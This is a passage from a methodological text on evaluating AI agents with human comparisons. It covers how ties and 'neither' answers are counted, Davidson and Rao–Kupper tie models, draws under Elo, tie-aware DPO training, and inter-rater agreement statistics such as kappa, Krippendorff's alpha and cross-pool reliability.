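Suppose one model ignores age, sex, fitness and status but matches people exactly on the other five features. With the effects that Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair list, its distance from human preferences is √(0.49² + 0.12² + 0.16² + 0.35²), or about 0.63. A second model that ignores only the number of lives has a distance of 0.51, so it counts as closer, even though most people in study 1 wanted cars to ignore all four personal features and to save more lives.

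## Counting ties and "neither" answers

When almost everyone chooses the third answer, as people did when Bigman and Gray asked about men and women, the result is clear however researchers count it. Ratings of agents are usually more mixed, as in the 2022 Minecraft contest, so researchers have to decide how to count draws when determining a winner.

### One set of answers, several results

Suppose 100 raters judge the flight example, and 35 choose B, 15 choose A, 20 call a tie and 30 say "neither". Researchers could report any of four figures for B.

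| Counting rule | Calculation | B's result |
|---|---|---|
| Drop ties and "neither" | 35 ÷ 50 | 70% |
| Split ties, drop "neither" | (35 + 10) ÷ 70 | 64% |
| Split both | (35 + 10 + 15) ÷ 100 | 60% |
| Count only B's wins, out of all answers | 35 ÷ 100 | 35% |

All four rules are in use. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, drops ties and "neither" answers when analysing votes on computer code. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) gives each chatbot half a win for a tie and excludes "both bad" votes. *3D GameDev Arena* gives each side half a win for either a tie or a "both bad" vote, and separately reports a "raw win" figure, the plain share of comparisons won.

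How researchers count ties and "neither" answers matters in current research on agents. *GameGo* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested three ways of briefing a coding agent that builds browser games: a short request, a full design document, and a compressed version of that document. Six experts played the finished games but did not judge how the agent had built them. Each expert compared 124 pairs per contrast, giving 744 judgements for each contrast.

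| First brief against second | Wins | Ties | Losses | Ties dropped | Ties split | Wins out of all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compressed against full | 487 | 176 | 81 | 85.7% | 77.3% | 65.5% |
| Compressed against short | 606 | 44 | 94 | 86.6% | 84.4% | 81.5% |
| Full against short | 369 | 209 | 166 | 69.0% | 63.6% | 49.6% |

Yang and colleagues exclude ties, so the compressed brief appears to beat both rivals about equally often, with win rates of 85.7% and 86.6%. Counting each tie as half a win puts the two results seven points apart, because the experts called a tie four times as often when the rival was the full document. The paper reports the counts needed for this calculation.

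With only two agents, dropping ties and splitting them always produce the same winner, because splitting adds the same amount to each side. They also give the same evidence about which agent is ahead, although one of Lee's calculations seems to conflict with this. For a fairly close pair of chatbots, the leader's share was 13.3 points above 50% with ties dropped and 10.5 with ties split. Lee calculates that researchers would need 186 answers to detect the first lead reliably and 300 to detect the second.

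But the 186 includes only decisive answers. If 21% of answers are ties, which is typical of close pairs in Lee's data, raters have to give about 235 answers to produce 186 decisive ones. Lee also appears to calculate both figures as about 3.3 divided by the square of the margin, even though totals that include half votes vary less from sample to sample. Correcting for that lowers the 300 to about 235 as well.

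With three or more agents, the way ties are counted can change their ranking. For example, if A and B each face a third agent, C, 100 times, A might win 30, lose 10 and tie 60, while B wins 65 and loses 35. If ties are dropped, A's win rate is 75% and B's is 65%, but if each tie counts as half a win, A's rate falls to 60%, putting B ahead. A developer who mainly wants to avoid doing worse than C would choose A, while one who wants to beat C as often as possible would choose B.

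### Coin flips and kidneys

Each counting rule assumes something about how undecided raters would have chosen if forced. Dropping ties assumes they would have divided in the same proportions as everyone else, while splitting ties assumes they would have divided evenly. In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) tested both assumptions in a survey about a moral choice.

The researchers asked MTurk workers which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. Each patient had an age, a number of dependent children and a number of alcoholic drinks per day. Everyone saw the same 15 pairs. One group of 60 people had to pick a patient, and another group of 62 could also answer "flip a coin". The researchers called the patient with more votes in each pair the majority patient. Both groups had the same majority patient in all 15 pairs.

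| Group and counting rule | Majority patient | Other patient | Coin flip | Majority share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | 751 | 149 | – | 83.4% |
| Free choice, coin flips dropped | 581 | 74 | 275 dropped | 88.7% |
| Free choice, coin flips split | 718.5 | 211.5 | 275 split | 77.3% |

If either assumption were right, its row would differ from the first only by chance. McElfresh and colleagues rejected both with chi-squared tests (p < 0.01). The tests probably overstate the evidence, because they treat every vote as independent although each person cast up to 15. The statistic for dropped coin flips is about 8.5, not far above the 6.6 needed for p < 0.01. With coin flips dropped, the majority patient's share was higher than in the forced group on 13 of the 15 questions, which gives some support for rejecting that assumption.

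The forced result lies between the two rules. Reproducing it would require assigning about 195 of the 275 coin flips (71%) to the majority patient. This assumes that the two groups held similar views and that people who freely picked a patient would have picked the same one when forced to choose. If so, the undecided people leaned towards the majority patient, but less strongly than the people who chose.

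No single percentage works for every question, however. On question 10, the forced group preferred the majority patient by 54 to 6, while the free group gave 22 votes to that patient, 5 to the other and 35 to the coin. Nearly all of the 35 would have to favour the majority patient to match the forced result. On question 1, the forced group preferred the majority patient by 38 to 22, while the free group did so by 31 to 5, with 26 votes for the coin. (The published table lists 2 coin flips for this question, but the totals add up only with 26.) Only about 8 of the 26 would have to favour the majority patient to match the forced result. These estimates are rough because each group had about 60 people, but they are too far apart for one rule to suit both questions.

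McElfresh and colleagues also give a hypothetical vote in which letting people say they are undecided changes the winner. When sixteen people must choose between X and Y, X wins by 10 to 6. When the same people may say they are undecided, X gets 4 votes, Y gets 5 and 7 people are undecided. Y then wins whether the undecided votes are dropped (5 to 4) or split equally (8.5 to 7.5). Six of the seven undecided people chose X when they had to choose, but neither rule takes this into account. The same could happen in ratings of agents if many raters slightly preferred B and a minority were sure they preferred A.

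### Modelling ties

Instead of dropping or splitting ties, researchers can fit a statistical model that predicts how often they occur. The usual starting point is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each agent a positive strength. If agent i has strength a and agent j has strength b, then

P(i wins) = a/(a + b).

With a = 2 and b = 1, agent i wins two-thirds of the time. The formula is equivalent to the 1/(1 + e^(−d)) used for forced choices in earlier sections, with d = ln a − ln b. It does not account for ties, so researchers must drop or split them before using it.

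Davidson's model, from 1970, adds one number, v, for how common ties are:

- P(i wins) = a/(a + b + v√(ab))
- P(tie) = v√(ab)/(a + b + v√(ab))

The probability that j wins has b in the numerator instead of a. Davidson wanted the odds between i and j to stay at a to b however many raters call a tie, so i's share of the decisive ratings is a/(a + b) whatever the value of v. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) traces the requirement of constant odds to the choice axiom of the psychologist R. Duncan Luce.

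Rao and Kupper's model, from 1967, starts from the idea that a judge may be unable to detect small differences. The rater perceives the difference between the agents with some random error and calls a tie if the perceived difference is below a threshold. The number t, which is at least 1, sets the threshold at ln t:

- P(i wins) = a/(a + tb)
- P(j wins) = b/(b + ta)
- P(tie) = (t² − 1)ab/[(a + tb)(b + ta)]

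The two models give different decisive shares even when they predict a similar number of ties. In the table, a = 2 and b = 1.

| Model | i wins | j wins | Tie | i's decisive share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 0.667 | 0.333 | 0 | 0.667 |
| Davidson, v = 0.5 | 0.539 | 0.270 | 0.191 | 0.667 |
| Davidson, v = 1 | 0.453 | 0.227 | 0.320 | 0.667 |
| Rao–Kupper, t = 1.5 | 0.571 | 0.250 | 0.179 | 0.696 |
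| Rao–Kupper, t = 2 | 0.500 | 0.200 | 0.300 | 0.714 |

The decisive share rises in Rao and Kupper's model because the threshold removes a larger fraction of j's wins than of i's. Agent j is weaker, so a larger fraction of its wins are narrow.

The majority patient's share of the kidney votes also rose, from 83.4% when people had to choose a patient to 88.7% of decisive votes when they could choose a coin flip instead. McElfresh and colleagues did not fit either model to these votes themselves, but their totals allow a rough calculation. It takes the strengths from the forced vote (751 to 149) and sets v or t so that each model predicts 275 coin flips. Davidson's model then predicts that 547 of the 655 decisive votes go to the majority patient, and Rao and Kupper's predicts 594. The actual number was 581, so Rao and Kupper's model comes closer, though its prediction is too high.

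This calculation pools 15 different questions, which could artificially raise the decisive share if people flipped coins mostly on the evenly divided ones. That doesn't seem to have happened, because the pooled share would still have been 83.4% if every question had kept its forced share and lost only the people who flipped coins.

Neither model explains the individual questions well. With one value of v or t, both predict fewer ties as the gap between the options grows. But question 4, which divided the forced group 42 to 18, drew 9 coin flips, while question 10, which divided it 54 to 6, drew 35. The models treat a crowd as a single judge with random errors, so a lopsided vote implies a large difference. In a real crowd, it may mean that nearly everyone shares a slight preference. McElfresh and colleagues describe two patients who differ only in that one has three drinks a week and the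 other four. When people had to choose, they overwhelmingly picked the lighter drinker, but most preferred to flip a coin when they could. Raters of agents might do the same if B were a little more polite than A and otherwise identical.

People also had different reasons for flipping a coin. In a second study, the researchers fitted several models to 20 answers from each of 106 people who had flipped at least once. The model in which people flip because the patients seem alike fitted best for 29 of them, and the one in which they flip because both patients seem deserving fitted best for 22. A neural network that doesn't explain why people flip fitted best for 30. With so few answers per person, the classification of any one person is uncertain. Still, a model of ties that assumes everyone has the same reason will be wrong about many raters.

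Modelling ties may improve predictions more than rankings. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) analyses 1.8 million Chatbot Arena votes and adjusts the Bradley–Terry model for similar chatbots and for ties. The adjusted model predicted new votes better, mostly because it allowed for ties, but the leaderboard order barely changed. A researcher who only needs a ranking can often use a simple rule for counting ties and check whether another rule changes the ranking.

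### Draws and easy tasks

Arenas often update ratings after every vote. In the Elo system, which comes from chess, an agent's new rating is its old rating plus K(y − E), where y is 1 for a win, 0 for a loss and ½ for a draw, E is the score predicted by the current ratings, and K sets the size of the change. If an agent rated 1100 draws with one rated 1000, E is 0.64 for the higher-rated agent, so with K = 32 it loses about 4.5 points and the other gains the same amount. A draw therefore moves the ratings closer together, on the assumption that it is evidence of equal ability.

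Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, tested that assumption on about 160,000 arena votes from three datasets. The votes compared text chatbots, search assistants and models that interpret images, and 30% to 40% of them were draws. For each of four rating systems, the researchers went through the votes in order, predicting each result from the current ratings and then updating the ratings. They ran each system twice, once with draws included in the updates and once with draws ignored.

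Ignoring draws when updating ratings improved predictions by an average of 0.5% to 3.0%, depending on the rating system, even though the systems still had to predict draws. These gains are relative, so Elo's accuracy on the search votes, for example, rose from 43.9% to 45.0%. Elo gained the most but was the least accurate system, so a researcher who already uses a better one can expect a smaller gain. Leaving out the same number of randomly chosen votes brought no improvement, so the gains can't be explained by fewer updates producing steadier ratings.

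To find out what draws had in common, the researchers had a language model rate 3,000 questions for difficulty and subjectivity. Draws were 1.37 times as likely on the easiest questions and 1.35 times as likely on the most objective ones. The gap between the two models' ratings made almost no difference. If two agents both book a simple flight correctly, the draw mainly shows that the task was too easy to separate them.

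By contrast, Lee found in another analysis of Chatbot Arena that pairs of models with a narrower margin had more ties (a correlation of −0.575). The typical share of ties was 21.1% for close pairs and 11.4% overall. Lee measured closeness by the margin between the two models in a pair, whereas Tang and colleagues used overall ratings, which can be a poor guide to how a particular pair compares.

They may also have counted different things. Tang and colleagues describe a form with three options, but Chatbot Arena also has a "both are bad" button. Their draw rate of 30% to 40% is about the combined share of ties and "both are bad" votes on that site, so their draws probably include both. Two good answers to an easy question and two bad answers to a hard one would then be counted the same way, which could hide a link between ordinary ties and closely matched models.

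In a study of agents, it helps to count ties separately for each task. If most ties come from a few tasks that every agent completes, using harder tasks will help more than adding raters. If ties occur on every task, the agents may really be similar.

### Ties in training

Developers who train models on comparisons have often discarded tied pairs or labelled one item the winner anyway. *TODO* (Guo, Yin and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from a widely used dataset in which two answers about a ballet dancer have identical quality scores, but one is labelled "preferred". Direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method that trains a language model on pairs without a separate reward model, would teach the model to favour that answer.

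Guo and colleagues replaced the Bradley–Terry formula in DPO with Rao and Kupper's. Training on a tied pair then moves the model's scores for the two answers closer together, or has no effect if they are already equal. With t = 1.5, the formula gives a tie a probability of 20% when the scores are equal but only 9% when they differ by 2, so an observed tie is evidence against the gap. Training on pairs with a winner also changes, because the winner's score must now exceed the loser's by a margin.

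Two small language models trained this way did better than the same models trained with DPO, both at predicting preferences and in tests of conversation. Ties don't explain all of the gains, because the method also did better on data without ties, where only the margin could have helped. The researchers treated two answers as tied when GPT-4 gave them the same quality score, so the ties were not human judgements.

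Like Flanigan and Si's model, the formula uses only the difference between two options, so it can't represent "neither". A developer who enters "neither" as a tie trains the model to treat two bad flight bookings as equally good, but doesn't train it to avoid either. To use the answer, the developer needs a separate label for whether each agent's behaviour was acceptable.

### Why "neither" needs its own count

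An agent can win most of its comparisons and still be unfit for use. If 30 of 100 raters choose B, 10 choose A and 60 answer "neither", B wins 75% of the decisive answers, even though at least 60% of raters found its behaviour unacceptable. That share could be higher, because some of the 30 may have chosen B as the less bad of two failures.

Splitting "neither" answers also makes a lead look smaller as those answers become more common, even if raters' preferences between the agents haven't changed. If B always wins two-thirds of the decisive answers and "neither" rises from 10% to 25% of the total, B's result falls from 65% to 62.5%.

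The two quantities can move separately in real votes. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) examined 1.26 million Chatbot Arena votes, cast from May 2023 to August 2024, on pairs of chatbots whose versions had not changed. Between January and August 2024, the share of "both are bad" votes on the same pair rose by an average of 1.91 percentage points a month, or about 14 points in total. The stronger chatbot's decisive share showed no trend over those months, with a margin of error of about 2 points either way. The "both are bad" share rose in all 14 pairs that had plenty of votes in both 2023 and 2024, from an average of 15.5% to 23.3%.

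The voters wrote their own questions, so harder questions could have caused the rise. Chen and colleagues had no access to the text of the questions, but adjusting for language, subject, difficulty labels and length reduced the trend over the whole period only from 1.71 to 1.57 points a month. The rise also appeared when they followed the same voters over time, so a change in who was voting can't explain all of it. They conclude that people came to expect more as chatbots improved, or looked at the answers more closely. Unrecorded changes in the questions could still explain part of the trend.

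Raters of agents may become stricter in the same way. If "neither" answers rise from 20% one year to 30% the next, a developer can't tell from those figures whether the agent got worse or the raters' standards rose. Chen and colleagues suggest keeping some unchanged systems in every round as a reference. When they corrected each chatbot's trend using the trend in other chatbots' votes, the average rise fell from 1.40 to 0.19 points a month. Studies of agents can use a stricter reference by showing new raters the same saved trajectories, so that the task stays the same too.

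Chen and colleagues also recommend the two-question form described earlier, with a forced choice and a separate judgement of acceptability. With this form, researchers don't have to decide what fraction of a win to count for a "neither" answer.

### What to report

The most useful data to publish are the number of raters who chose each option, for each pair of agents and each task, because readers can then apply a different counting rule. Pooled totals are not enough, since in the kidney study they would have hidden the difference between questions 1 and 10.

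Researchers should choose the main counting rule before they see the votes, then also report the result under the other rules. If the order of the agents changes, they should say which agents swap places and under which rule. For a ranking from a fitted model, they should name the model and give its estimate of v or t, and for one from running updates, they should say whether draws changed the ratings. If several raters judged each comparison, researchers should also give the rule for settling splits among them. That rule made a large difference in Jha's comparison of experts and crowdworkers. How researchers handle ties also affects figures for agreement between raters.

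"Neither" answers should be reported separately, with the dates when raters answered and, if the form asked, the share who found each agent acceptable. For the 100 raters at the start of this section, three sentences are enough to give the complete result: "35 raters chose B, 15 chose A, 20 called a tie and 30 said that neither was acceptable. B received 70% of decisive answers, 64% with ties split, and 60% with ties and 'neither' both split. B ranked ahead of A under all three rules."

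## Measuring how far raters agree

Researchers have several ways to measure how often two raters give the same answer. The result depends on how researchers treat ties, how many answers raters can choose from and how closely matched the agents are, even if the raters are equally careful each time.

### Raw agreement and Cohen's kappa

Raw agreement is the share of comparisons on which two raters give the same answer. Suppose two raters each judge the same 100 pairs of flight bookings, answering A, B or tie for each pair.

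| | Rater 2: A | Rater 2: B | Rater 2: tie | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1: A | 30 | 3 | 12 | 45 |
| Rater 1: B | 2 | 18 | 10 | 30 |
| Rater 1: tie | 8 | 7 | 10 | 25 |
| Total | 40 | 28 | 32 | 100 |

They gave the same answer on 30 + 18 + 10 = 58 pairs, so raw agreement is 58%.

Some of this agreement would occur by luck. Rater 1 chose A on 45% of pairs and rater 2 on 40%, so if their answers were unrelated, both would choose A on 0.45 × 0.40 = 18% of pairs. Adding 8.4% for B and 8% for ties gives a chance agreement of 34.4%. Cohen's kappa, from 1960, corrects for this. With P_o as the observed agreement and P_e as the chance agreement,

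κ = (P_o − P_e)/(1 − P_e) = (0.58 − 0.344)/(1 − 0.344) = 0.36.

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at the level of chance and negative for anything lower.

### Agreement without ties

At least one rater called a tie on 47 of the 100 pairs. If the researchers drop those pairs, 53 remain, and the raters chose the same agent on 48 of them. Agreement is then 91%, chance agreement is 52.5% and kappa is 0.80.

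Both sets of figures are correct, but they measure different things. The 58% is how often two raters give the same answer, counting a tie as an answer. The 91% is how often they choose the same agent when both choose one. The 91% figure leaves out nearly half the pairs, including those where the agents were hardest to tell apart. It also hides a disagreement about when to call a tie, since both raters called one on only 10 of the 47 dropped pairs. A report should therefore say, "The raters chose the same agent on 91% of the 53 pairs where both chose one. We dropped 47 pairs because at least one rater called a tie." *BrowserArena* reports agreement both before and after removing ties.

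*ReFigBench* (Fan, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that rebuild scientific figures as editable PowerPoint slides. People compared pairs of finished slides, not the agents' trajectories, and 30% of their 4,270 answers were ties. More than one person judged 154 of the pairs, and they agreed on 59.1% of them. An automated judge matched people's decisive answers 72.4% of the time. The paper concludes that the judge agrees with a person more often than two people agree with each other.

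The judge's 72.4% agreement with people excludes every human tie, and the paper doesn't specify whether the 59.1% agreement between people does too. With ties included, the judge matched people on only 51% to 53% of answers, with a kappa of 0.25 to 0.28, depending on how close two scores had to be to count as a tie. If the 59.1% also includes ties, people agreed with each other slightly more often than the judge agreed with them. But the 59.1% is based on only 154 pairs and is uncertain by about 8 points in either direction, so that order is in doubt.

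### Krippendorff's alpha

Cohen's kappa compares two raters who judged the same items, and it calculates chance agreement from each rater's own totals. This suits a comparison between a person and an automated judge, who may differ in how often they call ties. But many studies of agents have dozens of raters who each judge a few pairs. Krippendorff's alpha allows any number of raters and different numbers of answers per pair. It treats raters as interchangeable, pools their answers and compares the observed disagreement, D_o, with the disagreement expected by chance, D_e:

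α = 1 − D_o/D_e.

The simplest version of alpha counts all disagreements equally. The two raters in the table disagreed on 42% of pairs, so D_o is 0.42. Together they gave 85 answers of A, 58 of B and 57 ties. Two answers drawn at random from these 200 would differ 65.7% of the time. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.42/0.657 = 0.36, the same as kappa to two decimal places.

Other versions of alpha count some disagreements as worse than others. If researchers place a tie halfway between A and B and square the distances, a disagreement between A and a tie counts a quarter as much as one between A and B. Of the 42 disagreements in the table, 37 involve a tie, so D_o falls to 0.143. D_e falls to 0.350, and alpha rises to 0.59. This version can't include "neither", because "neither" isn't a point between A and B.

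The choice of statistic affects the measured level of agreement in real studies too. In *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), three people judged each of 400 comparisons of conversations about dementia care. Their agreement was 0.52 on Fleiss' kappa, which covers several raters and counts all disagreements equally, and 0.59 on a version of alpha that takes the order of the answers into account. Researchers should therefore say which version of a statistic they used.

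### Why "moderate" agreement means little

Many papers translate kappa into words using a scale that Landis and Koch published in 1977. On this scale, 0.21 to 0.40 is "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate" and 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial". The raters in the invented table therefore have "fair" agreement with ties and "substantial" agreement without them.

Scales for interpreting kappa use the same words for different values. A kappa of 0.52 is "moderate" to Landis and Koch but "weak" on the scale in *A Test of Reliability*, a medical study that reserves "moderate" for 0.60 to 0.79. *Min-Mid-Max Scaling, Limits of Agreement, and Agreement Score* (2020) calls the Landis–Koch cut-offs arbitrary. According to *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa*, what counts as good agreement depends on how people will use the ratings.

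Fixed labels also don't account for the study's design. Suppose two raters share a view of each comparison, but each reports it correctly only 85% of the time and otherwise picks any of the other answers with equal probability.

| Design | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Two answers, each correct equally often | 74.5% | 0.49 |
| Three answers, each correct equally often | 73.4% | 0.60 |
| Two answers, one of them correct 90% of the time | 74.5% | 0.26 |

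The raters are equally careful in all three designs. Kappa rises with a third answer because chance agreement is lower. It falls when most of the correct answers are B, because two raters who usually choose B will often agree by chance. Kappa would fall for the same reason in a study that mostly compares a competent agent with one that acts at random.

In extreme cases, kappa can be zero or negative despite high agreement. For *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026), two raters scored 14 AI models on several features. On one feature they agreed about 13 of the 14, but kappa was 0.00, which happens when one rater gives every model the same score and the other gives that score to all but one. The paper also reports a kappa of 0.00 for a feature on which the raters agreed about all 14. This is impossible, because kappa is 1 when agreement is perfect, or undefined (zero divided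 by zero) when every score is identical. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a study of legal summaries, raters gave identical scores on one quality 78.6% of the time, but kappa was −0.11.

When nearly every answer is B, high agreement is weak evidence that raters can recognise the few cases where A was better, so these results are less absurd than they look. The preferred statistic in the geospatial study is Gwet's AC1, which assumes less chance agreement when answers are lopsided. But AC1 can be high even when raters ignore what they are rating. Two people who each pressed B 95% of the time without watching anything would agree on about 90% of pairs, and their AC1 would be about 0.9 while their kappa was 0. Publishing the full table of answers lets readers check whether raters also agreed on the A answers.

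Agreement also depends on which pairs the researchers choose. The automated judge in *ReFigBench* matched decisive human answers 47% of the time when its scores for the two slides were less than 2 points apart, and 87% of the time when they were at least 10 points apart. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026) reports high agreement (kappas of 0.71 to 0.86) between two people who used written criteria to choose the better of two agent trajectories. But language models had already scored the trajectories, and the researchers kept only pairs on which a second automated check confirmed the preference, so the two people probably saw few pairs that were close in quality.

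### One rater and a panel

The dementia-care study also compared an automated judge with the majority of its three human raters. The kappa between the judge and the majority was 0.64, higher than the 0.52 among the humans. This doesn't show that the judge was better than a human rater, because a majority is usually more reliable than the individuals in it.

The Spearman–Brown formula predicts how much more reliable an average becomes as raters are added. Let r be the reliability of a single rating, the share of its variation that comes from differences between the items. The remaining 1 − r comes from individual raters' errors and tastes. Averaging k independent raters leaves the first part unchanged and divides the second by k, so the panel's reliability is

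R = r/(r + (1 − r)/k) = kr/(1 + (k − 1)r).

If r is 0.3, five raters have a reliability of 1.5/2.2 = 0.68, and ten have 3/3.7 = 0.81. Reaching 0.9 takes 21 raters. An r of 0.3 is plausible for preferences, because agreement between people who judged pairs of chatbot answers in *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) had an alpha of 0.25.

Wong and Paritosh (2022), in *k-Rater Reliability*, tested the formula on a simpler task. They twice collected 13 similarity ratings for each of 353 word pairs. Single ratings had a reliability of 0.574. Averages of 13 ratings had a reliability of 0.940 across the two replications, and the formula predicts 0.946. They recommend reporting both the reliability of single ratings, which describes the rating process, and the reliability of the averages, which are what people go on to use.

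The formula applies to averages, such as the share of raters who chose B. Wong and Paritosh know of no equivalent for majority votes, so researchers who use majorities should recruit two panels and measure how often the panels' majority answers match.

The correlation between individual raters, r, also helps to interpret results for automated judges. If r = 0.3, a new human rater no better than the others would have an expected correlation of 0.30 with any one of them but 0.45 with the average of five. An automated judge that reaches 0.45 against that average could therefore be only as good as a sixth human rater. A fairer test is to compare each human rater with the rest of the panel and see whether the judge does better.

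As with the simulated robot hand, adding raters doesn't remove a bias they share. Suppose that 10% of the variation in single ratings comes from how sensibly the agents behaved, 20% from a shared liking for politely written messages and 70% from individual differences. If politeness is unrelated to sensible behaviour, r is still 0.3 and a panel of ten still has a reliability of 0.81. But the panel's average rating has a correlation of only 0.52 with how sensibly the agents behaved. Adding more raters could not raise this above 0.58, because politeness accounts for two-thirds of the variation the raters share.

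The formula also assumes that new raters resemble the existing ones. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) applies it to a panel of five AI judges from different developers and treats the result as an upper bound, because the judges aren't interchangeable. The same caution applies to a panel that mixes travel agents and online workers.

### Agreement between two rater pools

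Members of one pool may agree with each other but not with members of another. Wong, Paritosh and Aroyo (2021), in *Cross-replication Reliability*, measure this with a version of kappa that compares raters only across pools:

κ_x = 1 − d_o/d_e.

Here d_o is how often a rater from one pool disagrees with a rater from the other about the same item, and d_e is how often they would disagree if each answer came from an item picked at random. In this invented example, two online workers and two travel agents judge four comparisons. Pairing each worker with each travel agent gives four pairings per comparison.

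| Comparison | Online workers | Travel agents | Pairings that disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, A | A, A | 0 of 4 |
| 2 | B, B | B, B | 0 of 4 |
| 3 | A, A | B, B | 4 of 4 |
| 4 | B, A | A, B | 2 of 4 |

The answers differ in 6 of the 16 pairings, so d_o is 0.375. The workers answered A 5 times out of 8 and the travel agents 3 times out of 8, so d_e is (5/8 × 5/8) + (3/8 × 3/8) = 0.531. This gives κ_x = 1 − 0.375/0.531 = 0.29.

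A low κ_x can mean that the pools hold different views or that raters within each pool disagree a lot. To separate these explanations, Wong and colleagues divide κ_x by √(κ₁ × κ₂), where κ₁ and κ₂ are the kappas within the two pools. In the example, each pool's members agree on three of the four comparisons, and chance agreement is 0.5, so both kappas are 0.5. Dividing κ_x, which is about 0.29, by 0.5 gives a scaled value of about 0.59. A scaled value near 1 would mean that people from different pools agree about as much as the disagreement within each pool allows. A real study would need far more than four comparisons.

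A clearly negative κ_x can be a real result, although Wong and colleagues write that κ_x is between 0 and 1 in theory and attribute their own negative values to estimation error. If one pool chose A on half the comparisons and the other pool always chose the opposite agent, d_o would be 1, d_e 0.5 and κ_x −1. Scaled values can exceed 1 when agreement within a pool is close to zero, because the formula then divides by a very small number.

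They applied the method to nearly four million judgements of facial expressions in videos. Raters in Mexico City, Kuala Lumpur and Budapest marked which of 30 emotions they saw, or marked that they were unsure. The table shows five of the emotions, with scaled values in brackets.

| Emotion | Within Mexico City | Within Kuala Lumpur | Within Budapest | Mexico City and Budapest | Kuala Lumpur and Budapest | Mexico City and Kuala Lumpur |
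|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Love | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.52 (0.91) | 0.48 (0.80) | 0.60 (0.96) |
| Sadness | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.52 | 0.47 (0.91) | 0.50 (0.85) | 0.49 (0.85) |
| Awe | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.12 | 0.08 (0.69) | 0.06 (0.28) | 0.04 (0.21) |
| Contemplation | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.12 | 0.07 (0.90) | 0.04 (0.14) | 0.04 (0.19) |
| Contentment | 0.45 | 0.64 | 0.23 | 0.27 (0.85) | −0.01 (−0.04) | −0.03 (−0.06) |

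Raters in all three cities largely agreed about love and sadness. Raters in Mexico City and Budapest rarely agreed with each other about awe, but they rarely agreed within their own city either, so the value scaled by within-city agreement is fairly high. Contentment shows a real difference between pools. Raters within Mexico City agreed with each other, as did raters within Kuala Lumpur, but agreement between the two cities was no better than chance.

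Agreement within Kuala Lumpur was higher than within either other city on all 31 labels. High agreement can come from a uniform group of people or an oversimplified rule, so this result alone does not show that Kuala Lumpur's raters were the best. Wong and colleagues attribute the differences between cities to the raters because the platform and form were the same. The videos may also have contributed, since raters labelled 13,422 in Kuala Lumpur and 27,666 in Budapest.

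Researchers can calculate all of these figures for ratings of agents if at least two people from each pool judge the same comparisons. Jha's data on experts and crowdworkers have this structure, so the method could help show how far disagreement between the two pools exceeds disagreement within them.

### How often people disagree with themselves

Some of the disagreement between raters would also appear if one person answered the same question twice. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) measured this in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, for moral choices rather than ratings of agents. They asked people recruited through Prolific which of two patients should receive the only available kidney, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session had 60 questions, six of which appeared in every session. They changed the order of the patients and their features to make the repeats harder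 to recognise.

The researchers ran two studies and analysed only participants who had answered at least half the questions, which left 19 of 30 in the first and 52 of 82 in the second. For each repeated question, they calculated how often a person gave their own more common answer. The table shows results from the second study. The last two columns are estimates based on the published averages and standard deviations.

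| Repeated question | How all answers divided | Person's more common answer | Two answers from one person match | Answers from two people match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three easy questions | At least 99 to 1 | 99–100% | 98–99% | 98–99% |
| Hard question 1 | 63 to 37 | 85.8% | 80% | 53% |
| Hard question 2 | 53 to 47 | 86.4% | 81% | 50% |
| Hard question 3 | 72 to 28 | 87.9% | 83% | 60% |

In one easy question, the favoured patient would gain 20 years of life and had two elderly dependants, while the other would gain 5 years and had none. In hard question 2, one patient would gain twice as many years, but the other had an elderly dependant and had waited longer. People changed their answers mostly on hard questions like this one. In the first study, which described patients by fewer features, participants gave their more common answer 90% to 95% of the time on the three questions intended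 to be hard.

On hard question 2, two people gave the same answer about half the time, but one person repeated their answer about 80% of the time. If people had answered at random, they would have disagreed with themselves as often as with others, so most of the disagreement between people reflected lasting differences in their views.

Boerstler and colleagues found a smaller difference when they trained models to predict each person's choices on all possible questions. Models of the same person from different sessions agreed 79.6% of the time, compared with 73.4% for models of different people. But they trained each same-person model on only one session, and each model in the different-person comparison on all of that person's sessions. With less data, the same-person models were probably noisier, which would make people look less consistent with themselves.

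Haste doesn't seem to explain the changes. On the hard questions, people took longer when they gave the answer they chose less often. When the second study asked people to confirm each choice, they reversed it on less than 2% of the repeated questions. Answers changed more often when a person's other choices suggested they valued the two patients about equally. The rate of change may be higher among ordinary raters, because the researchers recruited only people with approval ratings of at least 98% and dropped those who answered few questions.

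*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), a larger follow-up, found similar rates among 404 people who completed at least three sessions. On average, people gave their less common answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the question, and did so more often when each patient was ahead on several features. Models of the same person also matched slightly less closely the further apart the sessions were, so some people may have gradually changed how they decided.

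Some changes in a rater's answers may be improvements, and it would be a mistake to count those as errors. In interviews for *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), two people changed their minds, when the interviewer asked for their reasons, about whether a patient's dependants should matter. A rater of agents could also decide, after seeing several bookings, that it is more important than they first thought for the agent to ask before making a payment.

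Researchers can measure how consistently each rater judges agents by repeating a few comparisons on another day, with the agents' positions swapped. If raters contradict themselves nearly as often as they contradict each other, the agents may be too closely matched or the question too vague. If they repeat their own answers but disagree with other raters, they probably have different standards for sensible behaviour.

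## Repeating the study with different people and different words

A rater who gives the same answer twice may still disagree with most other raters. To find out whether ratings depend on the rater, researchers have to show the same trajectories to new people.

### New raters for the same web agents

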